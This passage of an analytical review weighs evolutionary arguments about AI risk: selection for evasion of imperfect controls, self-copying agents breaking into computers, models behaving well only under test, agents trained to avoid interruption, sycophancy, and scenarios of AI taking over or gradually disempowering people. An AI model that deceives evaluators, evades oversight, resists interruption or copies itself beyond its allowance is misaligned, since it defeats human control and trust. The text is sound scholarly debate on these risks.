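All this makes evolution faster and harder to forecast. Changes that a system learns or borrows enter Price's equation through the transmission term, which measures the difference between a variant and its copies. A forecaster who knew which AI systems were spreading could still be wrong about the next generation, because its members might differ greatly from their parents. Watching one family of models would not be enough either, since a dangerous trait could come from another family.

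### Why partial control selects for escape

Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect control on copying selects for the ability to evade it. Suppose that one in a million self-copying programs has a trait that halves its chance of detection, and that after each search the survivors multiply until the population returns to its original size. If each search removes half of the ordinary programs and a quarter of the evasive ones, the evasive programs become the majority after 35 searches. If each search instead removes 99% of the ordinary programs and 49.5% of the evasive ones, they become the majority after 4 searches, because the stricter search selects far more strongly for evasion.

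Still, strict control can succeed without being perfect. A search that removes 99% of programs also leaves few survivors in which a new trick could appear. If the search removes programs faster than they multiply, they die out. Smallpox vaccination eradicated the disease without reaching everyone. But Boudry notes that smallpox is the only infectious disease people have eradicated, which suggests that such successes are rare.

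*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, calls for central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". That would be hard to achieve when anyone can download and modify an open model. Other proposals in the paper are less demanding. People would have to approve any step a system takes to deploy or host itself, inspectors would trace where adapters and merged models came from, and routine tests would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. Selection would then favor deception less, so the tests could help even if they missed some systems.

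The question is becoming less hypothetical. In April 2026, according to The Brighter Side of News, the paper still described known agents as incapable of full self-replication. By July, Müller and colleagues could cite experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, or had broken into other computers to do so. The ecosystem scenario had lacked this step, though evolution also requires the copies to differ in ways that their own copies inherit.

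### Danger before human-level intelligence

Müller and colleagues think a critical threshold is the point at which AI systems can evolve towards ever greater complexity by themselves. They expect that this could come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. Much writing on AI risk concentrates on AGI, but they consider it an arbitrary and less critical threshold.

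Their best-known example is rabies, a virus that has no brain but changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. A simple system might also find human weaknesses, such as a taste for sugar or a wish for affection. An evolving system could do great harm without manipulating anyone. When cyanobacteria began to release oxygen, they made much of the Earth hostile to the organisms that already lived there. Self-copying AI would need electricity and computers that people also need.

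These cases show that a successful replicator can be dangerous without being intelligent, but not that an early one will be dangerous. The rabies virus evolved inside animals over a very long time, and it has never come close to wiping out its hosts. A newly escaped program would have no such history, although it might make up for this by borrowing code.

### A new major transition

Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith developed the theory of major transitions in a 1995 book. In such a transition, entities that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger whole, or life acquires a new way of storing and passing on information. An animal's cells, for example, descend from cells that lived alone. Now a skin cell's descendants die with the body, and selection acts largely on whole animals. According to QOSHE's *Evolvable AI*, a column about the new paper, only seven or eight such transitions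 have occurred in nearly four billion years.

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could bring another major evolutionary transition, a possible "Life 2.0". They see early signs in the growing complexity of AI systems, in new forms of heredity such as adapters and merged models, and in teams of agents that work as units. If companies began to copy or discard whole teams, selection would act on the team, and a trait that helped the team could spread even if it harmed individual agents. But AI has yet to cross two thresholds, because people still maintain the machines it runs on and limit how freely it can evolve.

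In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey distinguishes two senses of "major evolutionary transition". Some transitions only change how information travels, while others also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. Writing, for example, transformed human culture without making readers parts of a larger organism. AI has begun to change how information travels, but that alone doesn't make it a new kind of individual.

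The theory is of little help in predicting when transitions will happen. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry held that the past transitions could easily not have happened, and that there might be no more. Szathmáry accordingly makes his warning about AI conditional, saying that a transition in which AI replaces or dominates humans may follow if people fail to act.

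### What the view claims to foresee

Hendrycks thinks we can predict some basic traits of future AI without knowing how anyone will build it, just as people predicted eclipses long before they understood gravity. This comparison makes his forecast seem more reliable than it is, because astronomers could check their predictions against centuries of recurring eclipses. Antibiotic resistance is a closer parallel. Doctors can foresee that heavy use of a new antibiotic will favour resistant bacteria, but they often can't foresee which mutation will provide the resistance.

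The view is directional in the same sense. It predicts more evasion, deception and competition for resources where AI systems copy themselves under imperfect control. It doesn't predict the particular tricks, and its supporters think nobody can. They often quote the chemist Leslie Orgel's rule that "evolution is cleverer than you are". The view doesn't predict a date either, and Müller and colleagues advise "restrained confidence" about any timescale.

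Hendrycks goes further and predicts what he calls fitness convergence. If AI systems can rewrite their own goals, he expects those that care only about spreading to displace the rest, until spreading is all that any of them values. The biological record gives this end-state forecast little support, since evolution has produced animals that pursue food, mates and safety, but none that we know of whose only aim is fitness. Hendrycks could reply that no animal has been able to rewrite its goals.

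Even the directional forecast is open to objection, because Lewontin's conditions guarantee some selection but don't determine which traits it favours. Selfishness spreads by selection only if its covariance with fitness in Price's equation is positive. Boudry argues that whether it is positive depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. *Instrumental succession* adds that parallels with organisms can mislead, because evolution built animals' goals around reproduction, whereas engineers built AI.

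Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness also makes his forecast look better supported than it is. He often counts an agent as selfish if it takes over a clerk's job, even if it has no concept of a clerk. The same definition would cover a tractor that replaces farm workers. Evidence that AI replaces workers is therefore weak evidence about whether it will deceive people or seize power. To predict that, one would need to know whether deceptive agents leave more copies than honest ones. Boudry thinks they leave fewer at present, because companies retrain models when they catch them deceiving.

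## The view that human selection keeps AI evolution under control

Boudry's remark about retraining is part of a longer argument in *The Selfish Machine?*, which he wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but so does dog breeding. In both cases, at least so far, people decide which variants reproduce.

### Darwinian spaces

Their framework comes from Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Godfrey-Smith thinks populations can be more or less Darwinian, and he compares them along several dimensions, which he treats as a space. In a typical case, such as a species of finch, small differences keep arising, parents pass them on accurately, and the differences help determine who leaves more offspring. Empires are a marginal case, because they grow at different rates but don't have offspring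 in any clear sense. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves and some spread further than others, but the copies don't vary.

One dimension is the accuracy of copying. Evolution needs copies that are nearly exact, with a few errors to supply new variants. Animal and plant cells generally make at most one error in every ten billion DNA letters they copy. Computers can copy a model's files exactly, so new kinds of AI arise mainly when somebody retrains a model or builds a new one. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear which source of variation he means.

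AI also changes in larger steps than living populations, which mostly evolve through small modifications. Engineers can replace a whole design at once because they understand enough to guess what a change will do.

AI lineages also exchange parts, and Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens as lineages mix. This is their least convincing comparison. Exchange makes it harder to tell which lineage is winning, but it can help a useful trait spread, as it does with antibiotic resistance in bacteria.

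Boudry and Friederich argue that people's foresight matters more in choosing which variants to keep than in guiding which ones arise. For example, plant breeders sometimes use radiation to cause random mutations in crops, then keep the plants they like. The breeders don't direct the mutations, but they still determine which traits spread.

A population's position in this space doesn't determine which traits it will evolve. Two firms could copy, redesign and borrow in the same way and with equal foresight, yet one could end up with flattering assistants and the other with blunt ones because the firms wanted different things. To forecast the traits, we'd also need to know the criteria breeders use to select.

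### What dogs show

Biologists most often define a domesticated population as one in which people decide which animals breed. Most house cats choose their own mates, so many biologists consider cats only partly domesticated.

Dog owners have often killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. If biters would otherwise leave 10% more pups than gentle dogs, owners can cancel this advantage by keeping one biter in eleven from breeding. If they stop one in five, biters fall from half of the population to about 22% in ten generations. So a modest but steady intervention can outweigh a natural advantage. But the owners have to recognise the biters, because biting still spreads if they catch only one in twenty.

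Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that Lewontin's conditions cover artificial as well as natural selection, but they think he changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He shows that AI will undergo selection in a broad sense that includes dog breeding, but then uses evolution in the wild, where nobody chooses which organisms reproduce, to predict that AI will be selfish.

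AI systems are domesticated by the usual criterion, which is that humans control their reproduction. OpenAI's staff decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by copying itself and competing with other models. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to reject systems that seem deceitful or power-seeking, which would lower the fitness of those traits. They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. People bred some fighting dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI for lethality while controlling every copy.

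Human control is a disputed criterion for domestication. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue that domestic species emerged from a wider range of relationships with people, and that no existing definition reliably separates them from other species. A model that anyone can download and modify may be more like a cat than a deliberately bred spaniel, because no one oversees all the copies, even though people still make them.

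### Markets that reward safety

Hendrycks would reply that a manager facing bankruptcy can't select AIs as freely as a dog owner selects dogs. Boudry and Friederich answer by citing two dangerous technologies that became safer under competition.

Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. This is partly because engineers learned more about why aircraft fail and governments regulated airlines, but also because passengers wanted safe flights. Airlines therefore publicised their safety records and investigated every accident. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt it.

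Safety standards for nuclear power rose over the decades, although some early critics had predicted that companies would cut corners to build cheap reactors quickly. Nuclear power now has one of the lowest death rates per unit of energy of any source, even counting accidents.

These cases refute the claim that fierce competition always makes products more dangerous. But Boudry and Friederich picked two successes, so the cases don't show that competition usually makes products safer. Boudry also mentions a failure, the tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible. The outcomes differ partly because customers notice some harms more easily than others. Everyone hears about a plane crash, and the passengers bear the risk, whereas a smoker enjoys the cigarette today and falls ill decades later. Someone whose assistant gives pleasant but poor advice may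 never find out that it was poor.

Boudry and Friederich discuss two further reasons why AI might be harder to regulate than nuclear power. A nuclear inspector can look for a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas general-purpose AI could do harm in many unrelated ways. Engineers also understand reactors much better than the inner workings of large models. They concede that both differences make accidents more likely, but argue that neither gives selfish systems an advantage over obedient ones.

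### Selection for pleasing people

The engineer Eric Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing what selection acts on in nature and in AI development. Natural selection acts on whole organisms and favors those that survive and reproduce. AI developers select parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), designs, training methods and data. They judge these by how well the resulting system does its tasks, and don't reward the system for lasting. A developer can shut a model down and restart it days later without harming it. Many products also combine dozens of models that each run briefly and then stop, so it's unclear what a drive for self-preservation would preserve.

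Drexler accepts that AI systems can act as if they wanted to survive. Language models learn from writing by people who value their lives and seek power, and they can reproduce those patterns. He thinks reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could also produce such behaviour. For example, an agent rewarded for finishing long tasks gets less reward when someone interrupts it, so training might favour agents that avoid interruption. Drexler regards such habits as products of particular choices, and therefore as easier to correct than an animal's drives.

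In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay as *The Resource Frame* and added an argument about the burden of proof. He argues that people who think capable AI is inherently dangerous must show that every sufficiently capable system becomes a dangerous agent, whereas he needs to show only that some capable designs stay controllable. That may be enough for an engineer, but a forecaster needs to know which designs will spread, because a controllable design might lose customers to a riskier one.

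Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces selfishness to organisms' constant need to find food and energy to survive. An AI system needs electricity, but data centre staff supply it, and the need does not affect the system's decisions. People select technology for its usefulness. Heylighen infers that AI will become submissive and sycophantic rather than want to dominate anyone.

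Neither writer finds this wholly reassuring. Heylighen worries about chatbots that agree with people's unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions, and he reports that some people have become psychotic or killed themselves after such encouragement. Drexler mainly fears that AI will become so good at giving people what they seem to want that it damages their judgement and values. He compares this to social media feeds, which did what their designers selected them to do and still spread addiction and polarisation.

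This forecast is about the direction of change, and current practice supports it more than it supports a forecast of selfishness. But pleasing people is closer to exploiting them than Heylighen suggests. For example, an assistant that keeps a lonely person talking until three in the morning may be doing both.

### The exchange in PNAS

In an April 2026 paper on evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring, because nobody had bred cattle for intelligence. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He pointed out that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and that the programs that now outplay every grandmaster are no harder to control. This is good evidence that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire for power, but it's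 weaker evidence about agents that can write code and spend money, because a chess program can only choose moves.

Boudry then sent the journal a shorter version, *Domesticated, not feral*, which appeared in July with a reply by Müller and colleagues. Boudry had said that they overstated how close the danger was. They replied that experts disagree about the risk, and that governments should prepare for the worst outcome when the collapse of society is possible. They cited the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm.

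Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that the precautionary principle tends to leave out what people lose by going without a technology. During the Covid pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He accepts that a narrower rule against irreversible catastrophes might apply to AI. Both sides' arguments about precaution are about what to do while nobody knows which traits will evolve, and they don't help predict those traits.

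Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that people will probably have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and that this carries some risk. But he answers that breeders always worked this way, producing gentle dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

People can shape a trait without understanding its mechanism, as dog breeding shows. But an AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over, which a dog can't do. A company that misjudges one model may also install the same flaw in millions of places on the same day, whereas a misjudged dog puts its household and neighbours at risk.

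Müller and colleagues argued that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training, and that deceptive systems could use this leverage to gain the ability to copy themselves. Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive. A moth whose wing pattern fools birds leaves more descendants, so its genes benefit from the trick, whereas a deployed model gains nothing by fooling a user. In his view, the model is continuing a story as its training texts would.

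That may be a good account of why models deceive, but it matters less to a forecast than Boudry implies. A false statement can mislead a user even if the model has no stake in it. If false statements help a model pass its tests, developers will keep that model and build on it. The deception then gets the kind of feedback that Boudry finds missing, without any intent by the model.

Boudry and Friederich had considered a related objection, that a selfish system could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They call this nearly circular, because a system that hides in order to survive is already selfish. They add that a truly Darwinian explanation would require many generations of AI, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever correcting the trend. This argument limits what one can blame on natural selection, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't make a single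 deceptive system less dangerous.

### Going feral

All the participants agree that AI systems would evolve selfish traits without human breeders. Boudry and Friederich would expect the traits Hendrycks predicts if the systems copied themselves unsupervised and competed for computing time and money. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. The scenario corresponds to the ecosystem scenario of Müller and colleagues.

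Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral one day, by accident or because somebody releases them, and he supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents. He doesn't expect a catastrophe, because hackers and antivirus companies have fought for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He wants obedient AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. He acknowledges one exception to his optimism, which is that early humans drove many large animals to extinction. But he regards this as a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and dim ones, whereas feral AI would face intelligent opponents.

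AI systems that escaped human control would not necessarily evolve by blind selection. Boudry and Friederich suggest that very intelligent systems would plan their own successors, since they would have no reason to rely on trial and error. Neither dog breeding nor wild evolution would then be much of a guide, and a forecast would depend on those systems' goals.

The PNAS authors had also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues answered that he had missed the point, because scientists had known every conceivable route by which new animal diseases reach people, and stricter rules could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts this. He says that before 2020 many epidemiologists thought influenza was the most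 likely source of the next pandemic. Although he is optimistic about domestication, he expects that if it fails, feral AI will be just as hard to predict in detail.

In a separate letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh suggest how regulators might anticipate a failure. Regulators would ask whether an AI system can create new instances, pass on changes to its prompts, memory or code, and benefit from a selection pressure such as engagement or market success. Rana and Singh also propose that developers record the descent of each important component, and that no agent be allowed to rent its own computers or deploy itself unsupervised.

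### Whether breeders foresee side effects

Darwin knew that breeders change more than they intend to. He distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a chosen form, from what he called unconscious selection. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”* explains that unconscious selection happens without human oversight or a goal, and that Darwin gave it a fundamental role in the history of domestication. Boudry and Friederich mention potato breeders whose new varieties turned out to be poisonous.

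The side effects of selection have been measured in chickens. Over about fifty years, the growth rate of broilers, which are chickens raised for meat, rose from roughly 25 grams a day to about 100, largely because breeders selected for growth. Knowles and colleagues (2008), in *Leg disorders in broiler chickens*, scored how well 51,000 British birds walked. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk, even though farmers had already culled many of the lamest. The main risk factors were related to fast growth, though feeding and lighting also contributed. Bad legs were a correlated trait that nobody had selected for.

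The breeders' complete control over reproduction didn't let them foresee this, but it did let them respond, because a breeder who measures lameness can select against it. OpenAI was in a similar position when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Domestication makes a bad trait easier to reverse once somebody has noticed it, but not necessarily easier to predict.

Lameness is also easy to see, whereas deception interferes with the measurement a breeder would need. In a mathematical model by Harris, humans allocate resources, but selection still favours both real ability and deception of evaluators if the deception adds to fitness.

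### Whether competing breeders can choose

Another difficulty, raised by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in their April paper, is that when anyone can copy and modify a model, users, hobbyists and competitors all help to determine which versions spread. They thought this looked more like ecology than farming. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses its model may then select for engagement, and a criminal for the ability to attack computers.

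Boudry replies that domestication usually worked without central control. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without much thought, and produced many kinds of dog because they wanted different things. He expects similar variety among AI breeders to make it less likely that all AI systems will turn out selfish. He adds that if a criminal breeds AI for attacks, the harm comes from a human purpose and not from blind evolution.

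Variety protects people only when breeders want different things. Dog owners wanted hunters, herders and lapdogs, but chicken companies all wanted birds that grew quickly on little feed, and AI companies all want customers. In the simulated market for language models, training on sales tended to increase harmful content. Tracing that result to the human desire for profit settles only who is to blame. It doesn't change the forecast of which traits will spread, because the seller's motive doesn't make dishonesty less likely to spread.

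Boudry has some evidence for his view. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that AI companies are racing towards better alignment, based on newer models' higher scores on alignment tests. However, the tests are proxies for alignment, and a model that behaves well mainly when it recognises a test would also score higher.

Competition also selects among the companies that choose which AI models to release. Suppose that ten AI companies start with equal shares of a market, and one of them rejects any model that misleads customers, even if the model sells well. If that company grows by 5% a year and the others by 15%, its share falls from 10% to under 2% in twenty years. It remains free to set its own criteria, but they end up affecting very little of the AI that people use. The result would be different if customers could recognise honesty and would pay for it, or if the law held all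 ten companies to the same standard. Airlines had both kinds of help in maintaining safety, because passengers feared crashes and regulators applied the same rules to their rivals.

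## The view that institutions will drift away from human interests

An honest company can lose its market to less scrupulous rivals even if every AI system involved obeys its owner. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's labour, taxes, consent and attention. As AI comes to supply these instead, institutions could keep growing while people lose influence over them. That loss could become irreversible even without a sudden breakthrough in AI or an attack by it.

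*Position*, a version of the paper for the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, separates two kinds of influence. People have explicit influence when they vote or choose what to buy. They have implicit influence when an institution needs them. For example, a mine owner who doesn't care about his miners must still keep them fit enough to dig. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both kinds. They say that today's institutions satisfy people's wishes to some degree, and that this depends on conditions AI could remove. They don't claim that these institutions are just.

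### The economy, the state and culture

People influence the economy as workers and as customers. If competition pushes firms to replace their staff with AI, as Hendrycks also expects, workers who lose their wages also lose their influence as customers, because companies make what people with money will buy. Once managers have handed their decisions to AI as well, a firm's owners might still collect its profits but be unable to understand what it does.

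States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue a year, 60 of them from taxes on wages. If a tenth of the workforce strikes for a year, the government loses 6 units, so it would do better to grant a demand that costs 5. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and taxes on wages bring in only 10 units. The same strike costs the government 1 unit, so it can refuse the demand. The workers want the same thing and have the same legal rights as before, but they have lost most of their bargaining power.

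Oil states are a partial precedent, since several rely on oil revenue and give their citizens little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state that could ignore its citizens won't necessarily do so.

The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that liberal democracy spread because countries that educated and empowered their citizens had stronger economies and armies. If he is right, competition between states favoured democracy for two or three centuries but could work against it once machines replace citizens as workers and soldiers.

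Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on. This limited how harmful it could become, because a way of life that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write most of the stories, songs and arguments, and also keep people company, ideas can spread even when they leave people worse off. One such idea might be that people should hand over as much as possible to AI.

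### Why obedient AI isn't enough

If only one of the three systems changed, people could use the other two to correct it. For example, voters could tax AI companies to support people without work, or customers could boycott firms that fired everyone. *Position* argues that this remedy weakens because changes in one system spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which helps them replace more people. A state that depends on taxes from those companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI also gives the state new ways to influence what citizens believe, which makes it harder for them to organise.

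Such links can also work in people's favour. Voters who still have power can pass laws that protect incomes, and people with secure incomes can afford to take part in politics. The three systems start out serving people fairly well, so Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why the links would undermine this rather than preserve it. Their explanation is that competitive pressure to replace people acts on all three systems at once. The argument therefore depends on how strong that pressure is.

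Institutions can drift away from human interests without anyone wanting them to. An airline's board might ask its AI to cut costs within the law, and the AI might replace most of the staff. The finance ministry's AI, asked how to make up for the lost income tax, might sensibly recommend a tax on automated firms. A newspaper's AI might write whatever keeps subscribers reading. Each system would have done what its owner asked, but the ministry would now depend less on the airline's former staff for revenue, and the newspaper they read would have no particular reason to explain this to them.

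Making each AI more obedient wouldn't prevent this drift, because the selection acts on companies and governments. Institutions that rely less on people grow at the expense of the others, whatever AI they use. *Position* therefore says that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. It also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the drift.

### Two earlier accounts

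The idea that people could lose control without a revolt by AI is older than the paper. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described one route in *What Failure Looks Like*. Trial and error works well when success is quick to measure. A campaign can use it to find out how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the society he wants. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and those that aren't.

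Institutions would then pursue proxies more and more effectively. A police force that wants fewer complaints might at first prevent crime, but later find it easier to suppress complaints and hide its failures. People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. But as society became more complicated, they would need AI to choose the measures too, and would have to judge that AI by some other proxy. Christiano thought people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while.

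The second half of Christiano's post is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well until they can take over. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on such systems, but Christiano's explanation of why the process can't be reversed comes closer to depending on them. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated work to something like 100 billion AI workers, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that doesn't want to go back. Workers that were merely obedient would have no such preference, although their owners might.

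Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, wrote several versions of a different story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In the first, companies buy software to help managers, and it soon does most of the managers' work. Firms that automate make deals faster, so other firms have to automate too. The automated firms in mining, property, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with each other. They form what Critch calls a production web, which can run without outside supplies. It sells people plentiful, cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that it harms consumers. By the time people agree that its aims conflict with their survival, they depend on it too much to shut it down. It gradually uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

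In the second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper. All three versions end the same way. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so an observer can predict where they will eat without knowing who will lead. Likewise, he argues, someone who identifies competitive pressure can foresee that machines will replace people, even without knowing which jobs will go first.

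This end-state forecast is a clear example of how selection might make a distant outcome easier to predict than the next step. But the three stories are weak evidence for it, because Critch wrote their endings. To know that the process is robust, one would have to measure the pressure and show that laws, strikes and customers' preferences can't offset it. Critch notes that competition has sometimes raised safety standards, and he thinks its effects will differ between industries.

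### Too much selection or too little

The economist Robin Hanson also thinks that institutions are drifting away from what people need, but he blames too little selection. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and that war, famine and disease weeded out those whose customs served them badly. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and, among the world's elites, into a single shared one. In his view, activists change the norms of this elite culture quickly, for reasons that have little to do with survival, while peace and wealth keep almost any culture alive.

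Hanson worries about norms that are hard for one person to change alone, such as those about marriage and children. He isn't worried about technology or business methods, which firms can vary one at a time and which still improve fast. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline, and small, insular religious groups with many children to take over within a few centuries. A group of 400,000 that doubled every 20 years would reach about 13 billion in 300 years, if its growth never slowed and its children stayed in the group.

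In terms of Price's equation, Hanson thinks selection on cultural norms has become so weak that changes in transmission dominate. Kulveit and colleagues think selection on institutions remains strong, but that relying on people will change from an advantage into a handicap. The two views lead to opposite remedies. More rivalry between separate cultures might help with Hanson's problem, although he admits it would have serious drawbacks, but it would probably worsen the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

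The contrast is less sharp for culture, because Kulveit and colleagues also fear the loss of a form of selection, the one that used to eliminate ideas that destroyed the people who held them. Both sides could be right if selection on people's beliefs became weaker while selection on how companies and states are run became stronger. They also mean different things by failure. Hanson asks whether a culture will last, but a culture could last while making its members miserable.

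### Owners and their advisers

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that people who lose their wages can still own things. If AI systems aren't paid, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AI systems are paid, people can tax them. Davidson agrees that most people could end up with very little, but he calls that a concentration of power among a few humans and says that *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't explain how those few would lose that power.

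Duvenaud answers with historical examples. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. He concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep collecting a small rent forever, and these examples don't provide one. The aristocrats missed out on new wealth, but many kept their estates for generations. English kings also noticed that they were losing power. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II fled the country.

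Duvenaud has a better argument about scarcity. He expects people to live well at first, perhaps for a long time, until the machine economy has doubled enough times to run short of land or energy. Suppose people's incomes have risen tenfold, but automated firms have bid up rents a hundredfold. A tenant who spends the same share of income can then afford only a tenth as much land. Landowners are safe from this as long as the state enforces their titles, but the state may come under pressure to give the land to more productive users. So property protects people only if the state keeps protecting their claim to it, and the dispute is about whether it would.

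Davidson's other main objection is that if engineers have solved alignment, presidents and company heads can ask a truthful and extremely capable AI whether they are about to lose control. There are only a few dozen such people, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements. Davidson can't see why they would compete themselves into irrelevance after such a warning.

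In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit thinks it would help if everyone had a loyal AI representative, but companies and governments would have them too, and could pay for better ones. Today a person can sometimes outwit a large company because the company also relies on human brains. A cheap assistant would have less chance against the most powerful model a company could buy. A company's AI systems could also share information and act together, while those of private citizens would have different aims and might struggle to cooperate. Kulveit concludes that people would need a state committed to keeping them powerful.

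That is a good reply about ordinary citizens, but it doesn't address Davidson's presidents and executives, who would have the best advisers. The paper's defenders doubt that such people control their institutions in the way Davidson assumes. British officials do many things in the King's name without asking him what he wants, and a chief executive who stops serving the company's interests may soon lose the job.

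Davidson also constructs the most plausible version of the view he is criticising. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete. Truthful advisers are for sale, but most people prefer an assistant that plays down the danger, and they adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. Cautious people start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson finds this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but he guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

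The two sides also disagree about what would count as a loss. Kulveit and colleagues treat the end of human influence as a disaster in itself. Davidson thinks that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. So even if people will make fewer decisions, it doesn't follow that they will be worse off.

### Voters and past automation

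If people saw their influence slipping away, they would probably try to stop it. The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving this out. He says their feedback loops only make matters worse, and they show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. How people respond will depend on what they believe about AI as well as what it does. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause strikes, bans or conflict before such AI exists. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a social singularity.

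Kulveit and colleagues think opposition to this drift may not succeed. Duvenaud expects every politician to promise to protect jobs, but none to have a workable way of slowing automation, because a country that slowed down would fall behind. He adds that if 30% or 40% of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, a government might restrict civil liberties to stay in control. Davidson is more hopeful, arguing that people would understand the process better as it went on, because it is gradual, and that they would have powerful AI to help them respond.

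Jedlička's objection gives more reason to doubt the forecast than to dismiss the fear behind it. Opposition could preserve people's influence, but it could also provoke the crackdown that Duvenaud describes, or a conflict in which each side automates its forces to win. If so, more outcomes are possible than the gradual scenarios allow, and nobody can predict the future by extending present trends. Duvenaud himself doesn't expect the process to finish. He thinks it most likely that societies will either go partway down this path and then lose control of misaligned AI, or face a much faster takeover first.

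Past experience seems to count against this view. Machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries, and most people in industrial countries are far richer than their ancestors were. *Position* replies that earlier machines left plenty for people to do. A weaver who lost his trade to the power loom could find work that no machine could do, or at least his children could, and employers and governments still needed them. AI that could do almost any job more cheaply would remove that protection. This is a fair reason not to extrapolate from the power loom, but it also limits the view, because the older pattern may continue if people keep a large set of tasks that institutions need.

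### Evidence and early signs

Figures from 2025 suggest that institutions still depend heavily on people. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue in the 2025 fiscal year, although some of the income tax was on investment income. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records to study employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in those occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while older workers' employment had held steady or grown. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours. They could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The American records end in mid-2025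 and the Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so neither study shows the effects of more recent systems.

These numbers cover only jobs, the first step of the argument. No standard statistic measures how many decisions companies and ministries leave to AI without a person's review, or how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. Evidence is also missing on the most important step, which is that governments listen less to citizens whose work they no longer need. Researchers would have to separate this effect from the other reasons governments ignore people.

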